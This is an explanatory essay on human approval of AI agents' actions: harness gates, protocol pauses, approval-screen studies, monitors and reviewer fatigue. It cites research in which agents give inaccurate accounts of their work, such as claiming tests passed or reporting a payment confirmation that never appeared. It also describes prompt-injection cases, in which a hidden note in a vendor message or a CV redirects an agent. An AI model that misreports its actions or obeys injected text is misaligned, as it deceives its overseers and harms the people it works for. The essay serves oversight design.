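Suppose the agent is about to pay a €9,000 invoice at three o'clock on a Friday, and the rule requires it to ask first. The software has to do eight things, in this order.

1. **Intercept the call.** The harness reads the model's request, finds the rule and holds the request before anything reaches the bank. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, argue that such checks belong in the software that runs the agent. They consider settings in individual tools insufficient, because nobody knows in advance which route an agent will take. Their system uses the same mechanism for the agent's own questions.
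2. **Save the agent's state.** The employee may not answer until Monday, and the computer may restart before then. The harness stores the trace, the plan and the exact request, so that the agent can continue from that point. It should do this before it contacts the reviewer, or a quick answer could arrive with nothing to resume.
3. **Send the request.** The employee receives the proposed payment with a reference number and a deadline. How much the employee can judge depends on what the request shows.
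4. **Authenticate the reviewer.** The employee logs in, and the software checks that this person may approve €9,000. The answer has to come through a channel that the agent cannot use. If a reply by email counted as approval, an agent with access to the mailbox could approve its own payment, and so could a supplier who wrote "approved" in a message.
5. **Tie the approval to the exact arguments.** The harness computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the account, the amount or the invoice number. It stores the digest with the approval. Approval for €9,000 to one account then can't serve for €9,000 to another.
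6. **Check again before execution.** The harness confirms that the approval is still valid and unused and that the digest matches. It also looks up the invoice, because a colleague may have paid it by hand over the weekend or the bank details may have changed.
7. **Resume.** The harness sends the payment, adds the bank's answer to the trace and returns control to the model. After a refusal, it adds the refusal and the reason instead, so that the model can continue with the other invoices.
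8. **Log the decision.** The log records the reviewer, the time, what the screen showed, the arguments and the result.

Many designs omit the sixth step because the approval feels like the final check. The longer a request waits, the more likely the facts have changed since the agent made it.

### When nobody answers, or something breaks

If the employee hasn't replied by the deadline, a payment should count as refused, in line with IMDA's advice for supervisors who are unreachable. The log should still record "no answer" rather than "refused", since a company that studies its refusals would otherwise conclude that the employee objected.

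Treating silence as a refusal can cause harm. An agent might find a duplicate order and ask whether to cancel it before the supplier ships at five o'clock. If nobody answers in time, both orders will arrive. The harness can pass such a request to a second reviewer while there is still time. A company should decide on these exceptions in advance, because an agent that can describe any action as urgent would soon get around the default.

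After a person refuses an action, the model may try again with slightly different wording or use another tool. The harness can treat repeated requests to pay the same invoice as a single request and stop showing them to the person after the first refusal. It should also block other ways of getting the same result, including an email that asks a colleague to make the payment.

Worse, a broken connection can cause the harness to pay twice. Suppose it sends the €9,000 payment and the line drops before the bank replies. The harness can't determine whether the bank has paid, and if it tries again, the supplier may receive €18,000. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that the harness creates once for each approved payment and attaches to every attempt. If the bank has already processed a payment with that key, it returns its first answer instead of paying again. If the bank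 doesn't support such keys, the harness has to look up the payment before trying again, and ask a person if the result is unclear.

The harness should also mark the approval as used before it sends the payment. If it crashes between these two steps, the payment isn't sent and someone has to follow up. In the opposite order, a crash could leave the approval still marked as unused, and the payment could be sent again.

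When an employee stops a half-finished task, the agent may already have ordered 500 valves, emailed the supplier and prepared a payment, so ending the program is not enough. The harness first has to block all new tool calls, which Summer Yue's chat messages could not make OpenClaw do. It then has to withdraw the requests still waiting for approval and find out what happened to any call already on its way. After that, the employee needs a list of completed actions in reverse order, marking the ones that someone can still undo. The employee can delete the prepared payment, but cancelling the order may incur a fee, and the email has to be corrected with another email. An automatic undo would be quicker, but it could erase colleagues' later edits, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's trials.

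### Pauses in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI systems to outside software. In the 28 July 2026 version, the server, which is the tool's side of the connection, can interrupt a call to request something only the user has.

The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the sequence. The purchasing agent's client sends a payment request to a bank's server. The server ends that request by returning an "input required" result, which contains a question and usually a block of data called the request state. The client puts the question to the user, then sends the original call again with the answer and the unchanged request state. The server resumes from that data, so it doesn't have to store the call in the meantime.

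In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the server opened its own request to the client during the call. The new version no longer supports this. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it also removed sessions and moved long-running tasks into an optional extension. With that extension, the client checks progress periodically and can send further input, which suits a decision that takes all weekend.

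The specification uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Several steps in the sequence above are only recommendations.

| Rule | Level |
|---|---|
| The server pauses a call to ask the user | Optional |
| The client obtains the answers before it repeats the call | Required |
| The server protects the request state against tampering, if it affects permissions, access or business decisions | Required |
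| The server ties the state to one user, one request and a short expiry time | Recommended |
| The server prevents a second use, where the state is good for only one | Required |
| The client makes clear which server is asking, and lets the user decline or cancel | Required |
| Passwords and payment credentials go through a separate web page | Required |

A bank's server that ignored the recommendation could therefore meet every requirement on tampering and still accept an old approval for a different payment. A company should ask its bank about this before connecting an agent. The expiry time doesn't prevent an approval from being used twice either, and the specification warns servers to enforce single use themselves.

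Duplicates need particular care because resuming a call means sending it again. Each attempt must carry a new request number, including when the client repeats a call after a broken connection. The request number therefore can't serve as the idempotency key, and the payment needs a separate one. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that protection against repeated execution "is not directly enforced by MCP".

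The Model Context Protocol's rules on consent have become stricter. The June 2025 version only recommended that clients show which server was asking and offer clear ways to decline. The November 2025 version required both, and the draft for July 2026 keeps those requirements. The protocol also distinguishes a user who declines from one who cancels, for instance by closing the window without choosing. After a cancellation, the server may ask again later. Asking again once or twice is reasonable, but the current rules don't limit how often a server can repeat a question, so the client needs its own limit.

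When a server needs a password or card number, the protocol requires it to hand control to the user by sending them to a web page instead of asking through an ordinary form. According to Vercel's *mcp elicitation form vs url mode*, the client must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening the page, and must open it where neither the client nor the model can read what the user types.

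None of these rules makes the agent ask before it contacts the server. The server starts the pause, and only if its developers included one. By then the call has arrived and may already have disclosed confidential data. The server also receives only the client's message that the user accepted, which does not prove that a person saw the question. The purchasing department therefore still needs the gate in its own harness.

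### Pauses in Agent2Agent

In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, the other party is an agent with its own task. Each task has a state, and "input required" marks a pause. The VIPS teaching site explains that the receiving agent stops, asks its question and continues once the caller answers. The task keeps the same ID, so the caller can disconnect and return hours later.

Version 1.0 has nine task states, including one for a task that needs authentication before it can proceed and one for a task that the agent has rejected, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The caller can also send a request to cancel, which is useful for stopping a half-finished task but can't recall goods that the supplier has already shipped. The client must state the protocol version with every request, because an agent treats a request without one as version 0.3. An agent that supports only 1.0 then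 returns an error.

"Input required" means the caller has to answer, and in A2A the caller is often another agent. If the supplier's agent asks whether it may send a more expensive valve, the purchasing agent can agree within a second, and both systems will record the question as properly answered. To involve the employee, the company's harness has to detect that the answer commits the company to a higher price, and hold the answer as it would a payment.

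## Deciding what the reviewer is shown

Even when an agent pauses at the right moment, the reviewer can approve the wrong thing, because the request may leave out important facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

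| What the agent does | What a check of that step alone finds |
|---|---|
| Reads the invoices and the vendor's note | The agent needs them for the task |
| Copies raw rows into report.csv | Nobody outside the company receives anything |
| Asks to send report.csv to the auditor | The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary |

If the agent had instead ignored the note and filled report.csv with totals, the approval prompt would have been identical, with the same tool, file name and auditor. A reviewer who sees only the prompt can't tell the two requests apart, so they will refuse the harmless ones at the same rate as the harmful ones.

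Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because it becomes visible only when someone connects the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Waghmare and Sufi's guard tracks what an agent has read and can make it pause before some cumulative violations, but the reviewer still needs to see what is wrong.

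As a remedy, Hossain and colleagues propose an approval screen backed by separate software that records what the agent actually did and tracks which data each file came from. The screen shows the combined effect of the pending action beside the user's original instruction.

### The agent's account and the record

Agents often misdescribe their own work, so letting them explain their earlier steps would be simpler but unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents gave to real developers. In 37% of them, at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what they showed. The paper also classified 339 claims that agents took back after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated how well the task had gone.

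*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their tool-call logs in the same collection of developers' sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one in eleven actions. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report listing them all would be too long to be useful. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. An employee who approves a plan and later reads a matching report could easily take the match as confirmation that the agent followed the plan.

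Some of the false claims were simple. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only text searches and no test run. (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no reliable rate for such claims, because the model they used to judge them was too lenient towards the agents.)

These coding agents were working for developers, whose requests may have been vague. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on a clearer task, in which they had to review a set of files and report how they had done it. In 68% of runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening one. In 80% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed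 planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

False accounts can also lead to further actions. In a booking task from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a payment button and reported a payment confirmation message that had never appeared. It then created calendar entries for the reservation. If it had asked a person to approve those entries and explained that the booking was paid, the explanation would have been plausible but false.

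An independent record avoids this problem because the harness writes it as the calls happen, whatever the agent later reports. Users seem to want such a record. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users questioned whether agents' summaries were reliable and preferred displays based on observable actions.

But a reviewer who sees a record of commands may still not know what those commands do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. In one example, a user asked an agent to replace a single word in a file, and the prompt showed a long chain of shell commands. Short commands can be just as opaque. Running "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving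 it permits whatever code the script contains.

Zhong and colleagues' solution is a file system that lets an agent run a command but holds back the changes to files. The user sees a list of the files the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could inspect the changes noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. Seeing the actual changes is a better basis for a decision than a prediction of what a command will do, but this works only for changes that software can hold back. The file system can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so it requires permission before access to sensitive files.

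### Tracking where the data came from

The system that Hossain and colleagues built, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records each tool call with its actual arguments and effects. It also keeps a family tree of files and other data. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the ledger applies this rule:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the lineage of z, the set of everything z descends from. The rule means that a new file's lineage includes at least the lineages of all its inputs. If the agent copies the raw rows through three other files and names the last one report.csv, the raw rows are still in the lineage of report.csv.

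The rule is deliberately cautious, since it keeps an input in the lineage even if none of its contents reached the new file. Lineage alone would be too cautious for the auditor's file, because a file of totals also descends from the raw rows the agent added up. To tell the permitted file from the forbidden one, the software also has to check whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

Before a consequential action, a monitor compares the action's effect with what the user allowed. Let P be the user's policy, S the recorded state of files and permissions, and a the proposed action. Φ(S, a) is the effect the action would have, given everything that has happened so far. The verdict V(P, S, a) is one of three:

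- **U (unknown)** if the record is too incomplete to establish what the action involves.
- **B (violation)** if the record is complete and Φ(S, a) breaks P.
- **A (allowed)** in all other cases.

The monitor first checks whether the record is complete, so it never treats a gap as permission or as a violation. This distinction helps the reviewer, who can refuse a request at once if the agent copied the raw rows, but might settle it by opening the file if nobody knows where the file came from.

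The approval screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact tool, file and recipient, and the file's history. Just above the buttons, it states the combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement. The screen does not show the monitor's verdict, so the reviewer has to compare the effect with the restriction.

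The wording could be clearer. A file of totals is also "built from" raw rows, so a reviewer might reasonably approve the request. "The attachment contains individual invoice rows" would leave less room for doubt.

### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four interfaces and decided on 12 requests, six harmful and six harmless, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, in workflows of up to 12 steps. Some violations were local and others cumulative.

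| Interface | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | The exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The arguments, the user's instruction and every event in order of time | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
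| Ledger | The same facts as the full log, arranged around the effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points when reviewers saw the full log instead of the plain prompt. They fell by another 8.3 points when the same facts were rearranged in the ledger.

After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the rearrangement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing harmful approvals. Only 20 people used each interface. The researchers describe the results as exploratory, and they hadn't preregistered the analysis, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to a method before seeing the data.

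The evidence that the ledger saves time is a little stronger. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for this difference (0.1 to 11 seconds) just excludes zero. They also answered more questions about the situation correctly with the ledger (81.7% against 76.7%), but the interval for that difference includes zero. Both the log and the ledger took much more effort than the plain prompt.

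A designer choosing between a full log and a plain prompt can therefore be fairly confident that showing the facts helps, but has only weak grounds for preferring one arrangement of them. The ledger was also no better for violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these cases, which might need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

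Half the requests in the study were harmful, so its rates are hard to apply to ordinary work. Suppose the purchasing department receives 1,000 invoices, two of them false. At the ledger's rates, the employee would catch one or two false invoices and refuse about 141 genuine ones. But with so few false invoices, approval fatigue would probably lead the employee to approve more invoices of both kinds. The study is therefore better for comparing the interfaces than for predicting how well any of them would work in an office.

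### How often the monitor is right

Everyone who used the ledger in this study saw a correct statement of the effect. A company would have to rely on the monitor to produce one, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without reviewers.

The researchers gave the software 120 harmful requests. It flagged 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. Of 120 harmless requests, it flagged 5 and returned "unknown" for 2. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones, so harm spread over several steps was harder for the software to detect too. When the researchers removed the links between files, it caught 48 of the cumulative violations. When they removed the comparison with the user's own policy, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning about "sensitive data" evidently works less well than checking what the particular user prohibited.

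They also used the monitor as a gate on two agents, each a small language model, and blocked both violations and unknowns. Each model had 120 runs with an attack and 120 without one.

| | Attack runs that did harm, without gate | With gate | Harmless tasks completed, without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 6 | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 | 7 | 110 | 106 |

These are good results for a check that takes about 24 milliseconds and needs no person. They come from 24 attack scenarios that the researchers wrote and ran repeatedly, so a determined attacker might do better. The monitor also depends on a complete record. When part of the record was missing, it caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. The same problem would arise if a purchasing agent used a supplier's tool that reported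 nothing to the company's harness.

Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing, instead of blocking them. This division of work seems sensible, because if software can already establish that a file contains the forbidden rows, asking an employee to confirm this mostly adds a chance that they will approve the file by mistake.

Violations that the monitor misses are more troublesome, because the reviewer then gets a calm, precise statement that leaves out the crucial fact. Hossain and colleagues say future work should test whether reviewers notice wrong or incomplete statements.

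### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, the Microsoft agent that asks users to approve its plan. They first watched 12 people use its existing display, which lists every step along with summaries and screenshots. The participants found it long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. One participant believed a log entry that listed three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

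The researchers then tried three other designs with another 12 people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, even though the agent had carried out one of the steps incorrectly. A list of the task's requirements, with evidence for each, worked best.

For the final experiment, they built that list into a new display. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, showed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the old one for the other four.

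| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made checking faster but not much more accurate. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers. With the new display, they were also more confident when they were wrong. These estimates are rough because the study had only twelve participants, but the design probably explains the higher confidence. The display's marks were based on the agent's reasoning, so whenever that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, a green tick appeared beside it.

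This is a good argument for basing displays on an independent record, as the ledger does. But a mistaken monitor could mislead people in the same way, so an independent record may not solve the problem. Until someone tests this, designers would do well to show reviewers the evidence instead of green ticks.

Reviewers look harder when something has visibly gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily found faults that made a check fail, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misread evidence that did expose it. A prompt that shows reviewers a contradiction directly may therefore help more than one that gives them all the material they need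 to find it.

Samir Passi, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, has argued that the usual approach to transparency in agents is incompatible with effective oversight, an argument cited by Mitchell and colleagues, who include Passi. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) attribute the problem to "technology-centered" transparency, in which builders display whatever the system makes easy to display. They describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking the work would have meant reading 7,230 words. Passi and Singh argue that asking the agents to explain themselves would be no substitute, because such explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

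They recommend showing the few signs that let a person recognise a failure in time to act. A biologist in their fieldwork used a simple plot to check an agent's analysis of how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so if one line on the plot doesn't rise as the other falls, something is wrong. But the same biologist described an error that shifted every label by one video frame and left the plot looking plausible. Some failures won't affect the chosen signs, so the complete record still has to be available behind the summary.

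### Two prompts for one payment

For the purchasing agent, a useful sign is whether the goods have arrived. Suppose the employee has told it to pay this week's invoices, but only for goods that have arrived. A supplier emails to say that 225 valves were delivered on Thursday. The agent enters the delivery in the company's records, matches it to the order and the invoice, and asks to pay. A conventional prompt might look like this:

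> **The purchasing agent wants to make a payment.**
> Supplier: Hartmann Valves
> Amount: €9,000
> Reason given: invoice 2093 matches the order and the delivery record
>
> Allow / Refuse

Every line is true. The supplier is genuine, the amount is right, and the invoice does match the delivery record. But the agent wrote that record itself, on the word of the company that wants the money. The employee would have to go through the agent's earlier actions to find this out. A better prompt would do that work:

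> **Your instruction on Monday:** "Pay this week's invoices, but only for goods that have arrived."
>
> **Payment:** €9,000 to Hartmann Valves, account ending 4417, for invoice 2093
>
> **Effect:** You would pay for 225 valves that only the supplier has reported as delivered.
>
> **Evidence:** The agent entered the delivery on Thursday at 14:06, after reading an email from the supplier. *Open entry / Open email*
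>
> **Missing:** The warehouse system has sent no records since Wednesday evening.
>
> Pay / Refuse / Hold and ask the warehouse

The harness takes the instruction from the employee's original message and the payment details from the tool call, then ties the approval to that call. It fills in the effect and the evidence from its own record. The prompt no longer shows the agent's reason for the payment, but the employee could still open it, labelled as the agent's own explanation. The prompt contains no accusation of fraud against the supplier, because the valves may well be in the warehouse. The third button lets the employee find out whether they are without blocking a legitimate payment.

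All this takes longer to read. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, forty requests would take about 22 minutes with the ledger and 11 with the plain prompt. The department could save much of that time by showing the full version only for payments with a conflict or a gap in the evidence. The rest could appear in a single list, with one line each, such as "60 gaskets, received by the warehouse on Tuesday, €480". The employee can check that line against the warehouse's own entry, which the agent has no permission to write.

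## Testing whether reviewers catch harmful actions

An employee who works through such a list every week leaves a log of approvals, but the company can't tell from it whether they would have refused a false invoice. Nor does a low rejection rate prove that they are rubber-stamping. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, an employee who refuses those 20 and 10 harmless ones has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random without reading. To tell them apart, the company has to know which requests were harmful, and the surest way is to plant some harmful requests itself.

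### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it changed how its coding agent asks for permission. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026). The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

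Only 143 of the testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. (This is the lower of the two rates in the £5,000 invoice example.) An automatic checker, a separate model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
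| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands that came later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start, and the article doesn't say whether the timing of the command was random.

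The study probably underestimates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, and some may have thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The article describes the command only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe actions. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making its own checker the default, so it stood to benefit if people did badly.

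Even with these reservations, 13.6% is so low that a company shouldn't assume its own reviewers are good at catching harmful actions. But the figure isn't a good estimate of how well an employee who pays invoices from the company's account would do.

### What reviewers do at work

Anthropic also published records of ordinary use, in which users refused 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of plans. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but refusing a plan is also the normal way to ask for a change, so many of these refusals may have had nothing to do with harm. And if nearly all single permission prompts are for harmless actions, refusing 3% could be about right.

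The figures on people who avoid prompts are easier to interpret. Sixty-two percent of all users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In the command-line version, 49.5% of active users have written a rule that lets some commands through without a prompt. For 5%, the rule covers every command. Another 43% have a rule that allows, for example, any Python program, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything.

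Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

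Developers who knew about the risks didn't report being more careful either. Among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports, so developers who follow such news may just be more candid about their habits. Only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so most of the others would have no record to check their impressions against.

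Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking them closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period.

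The rise in approvals looks like growing carelessness, but the agents may also have improved. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that if it got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a later analysis of the same data by some of the same researchers, confirmed the rise. It also found that although reviewers commented less often, their comments stayed just as specific and as likely to ask for a change, which weakens the case for carelessness. Without planted errors, nobody can tell from these records whether reviewers were missing more.

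### Noticing that something is wrong

A reviewer can also fail because the agent has been compromised to act against them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people, who each worked through three of nine realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent recommend the wrong candidate. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual, and the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing.

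| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that halted the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack, and technical professionals did no better than others. The interrupting alert helped most when the answer was easy to check. It raised the share who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain, but even the best result left three-quarters of the attacks unnoticed.

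People who saw warnings but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't reveal their mistakes. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's hidden faults worked like errors planted to test reviewers. The 36 programmers fixed 28 of 71 faults that the available checks didn't expose. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time on the task was a better guide, as they averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

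A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, so the evidence that the effect fades is only suggestive.

### Why attention fails

Psychologists described the underlying problem long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed automated industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, where engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both jobs and that automation makes them worse at each.

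People stop watching effectively when very little happens. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when there is hardly anything to see. Plant managers tried to hold operators' attention by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as an employee can click "Pay" without noticing what they are approving.

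Operators fail to take over from automation because skills fade when people don't use them. An operator who has only watched for a year may have to deal with an unusual fault that would challenge someone who does the work every day. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. The job is also contradictory, because a company installs a machine that does the work better than a person, then asks the person to check that it is working properly.

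Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or to assume all is well when it raises no alert, adds to the problem. The essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to raise an alert, the people relying on it missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for people without an aid. If the purchasing department adds software that flags suspicious invoices, the employee may well look less closely at those without a flag.

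People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they are not tired or trusting. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for targets, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage. When targets become rare, the share that people miss can rise from 10% to 30% or 40%. This is mostly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, not because they get worse at telling targets from harmless objects.

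In a simple model of this, the employee's suspicion of each invoice is a score. The scores follow a bell curve around 0 for genuine invoices and around 2 for false ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The employee refuses every invoice that scores above some threshold.

| Threshold for refusing | Catch rate | Wrongful refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |

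The employee is equally good at telling false invoices from genuine ones in every row. When false invoices are rare, a high threshold for refusing them is partly sensible, because with a low one the employee would refuse dozens of genuine invoices for every false one. But people who slip into a high threshold through habit aren't accounting for how much a false invoice would cost. Telling the employee to concentrate harder may not change the threshold.

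Catch rates may differ so much between studies partly because harmful actions were rarer in some than in others. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were harmful and each person decided on only 12. People with a plain prompt refused 45% of the harmful ones. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The two studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

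Asking for more approvals can let more harm through if the reviewer's attention runs out. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes less reliable with each one. When all 125 actions in a set went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions were sent. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. The simulation involved no people, and its result follows from the assumption about fatigue, so it shows that asking for too many approvals can backfire but not how often this happens.

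Beyond fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI systems wears down the attention, critical judgement and professional skill that reviewers need. They cite studies of people who use AI to write and make decisions, and reports from developers who feel increasingly distant from their code. Together with Bainbridge's argument, this evidence makes the claim plausible, but it remains unproven for people who oversee agents. The decline that Anthropic found happened within a single session, and the reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed for months may have been responding to better code. Settling the question would require repeated planted tests of the same people over a year or more.

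### How to plant a test

Airports already test their screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, required in many countries, that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training. A purchasing department could do something similar with invoices.

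1. **Choose the cases.** These should imitate harm that the department really fears, such as a changed bank account, a second invoice for the same goods or a delivery that only the supplier has reported. Several experienced buyers should agree beforehand that each one deserves a refusal. In Turan's study, three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous. If colleagues disagree about a case, a "miss" may be only a difference of opinion.
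2. **Make them harmless.** The harness creates the request itself, with no payment behind it. Approving it therefore does nothing, and the invoice never enters the company's accounts.
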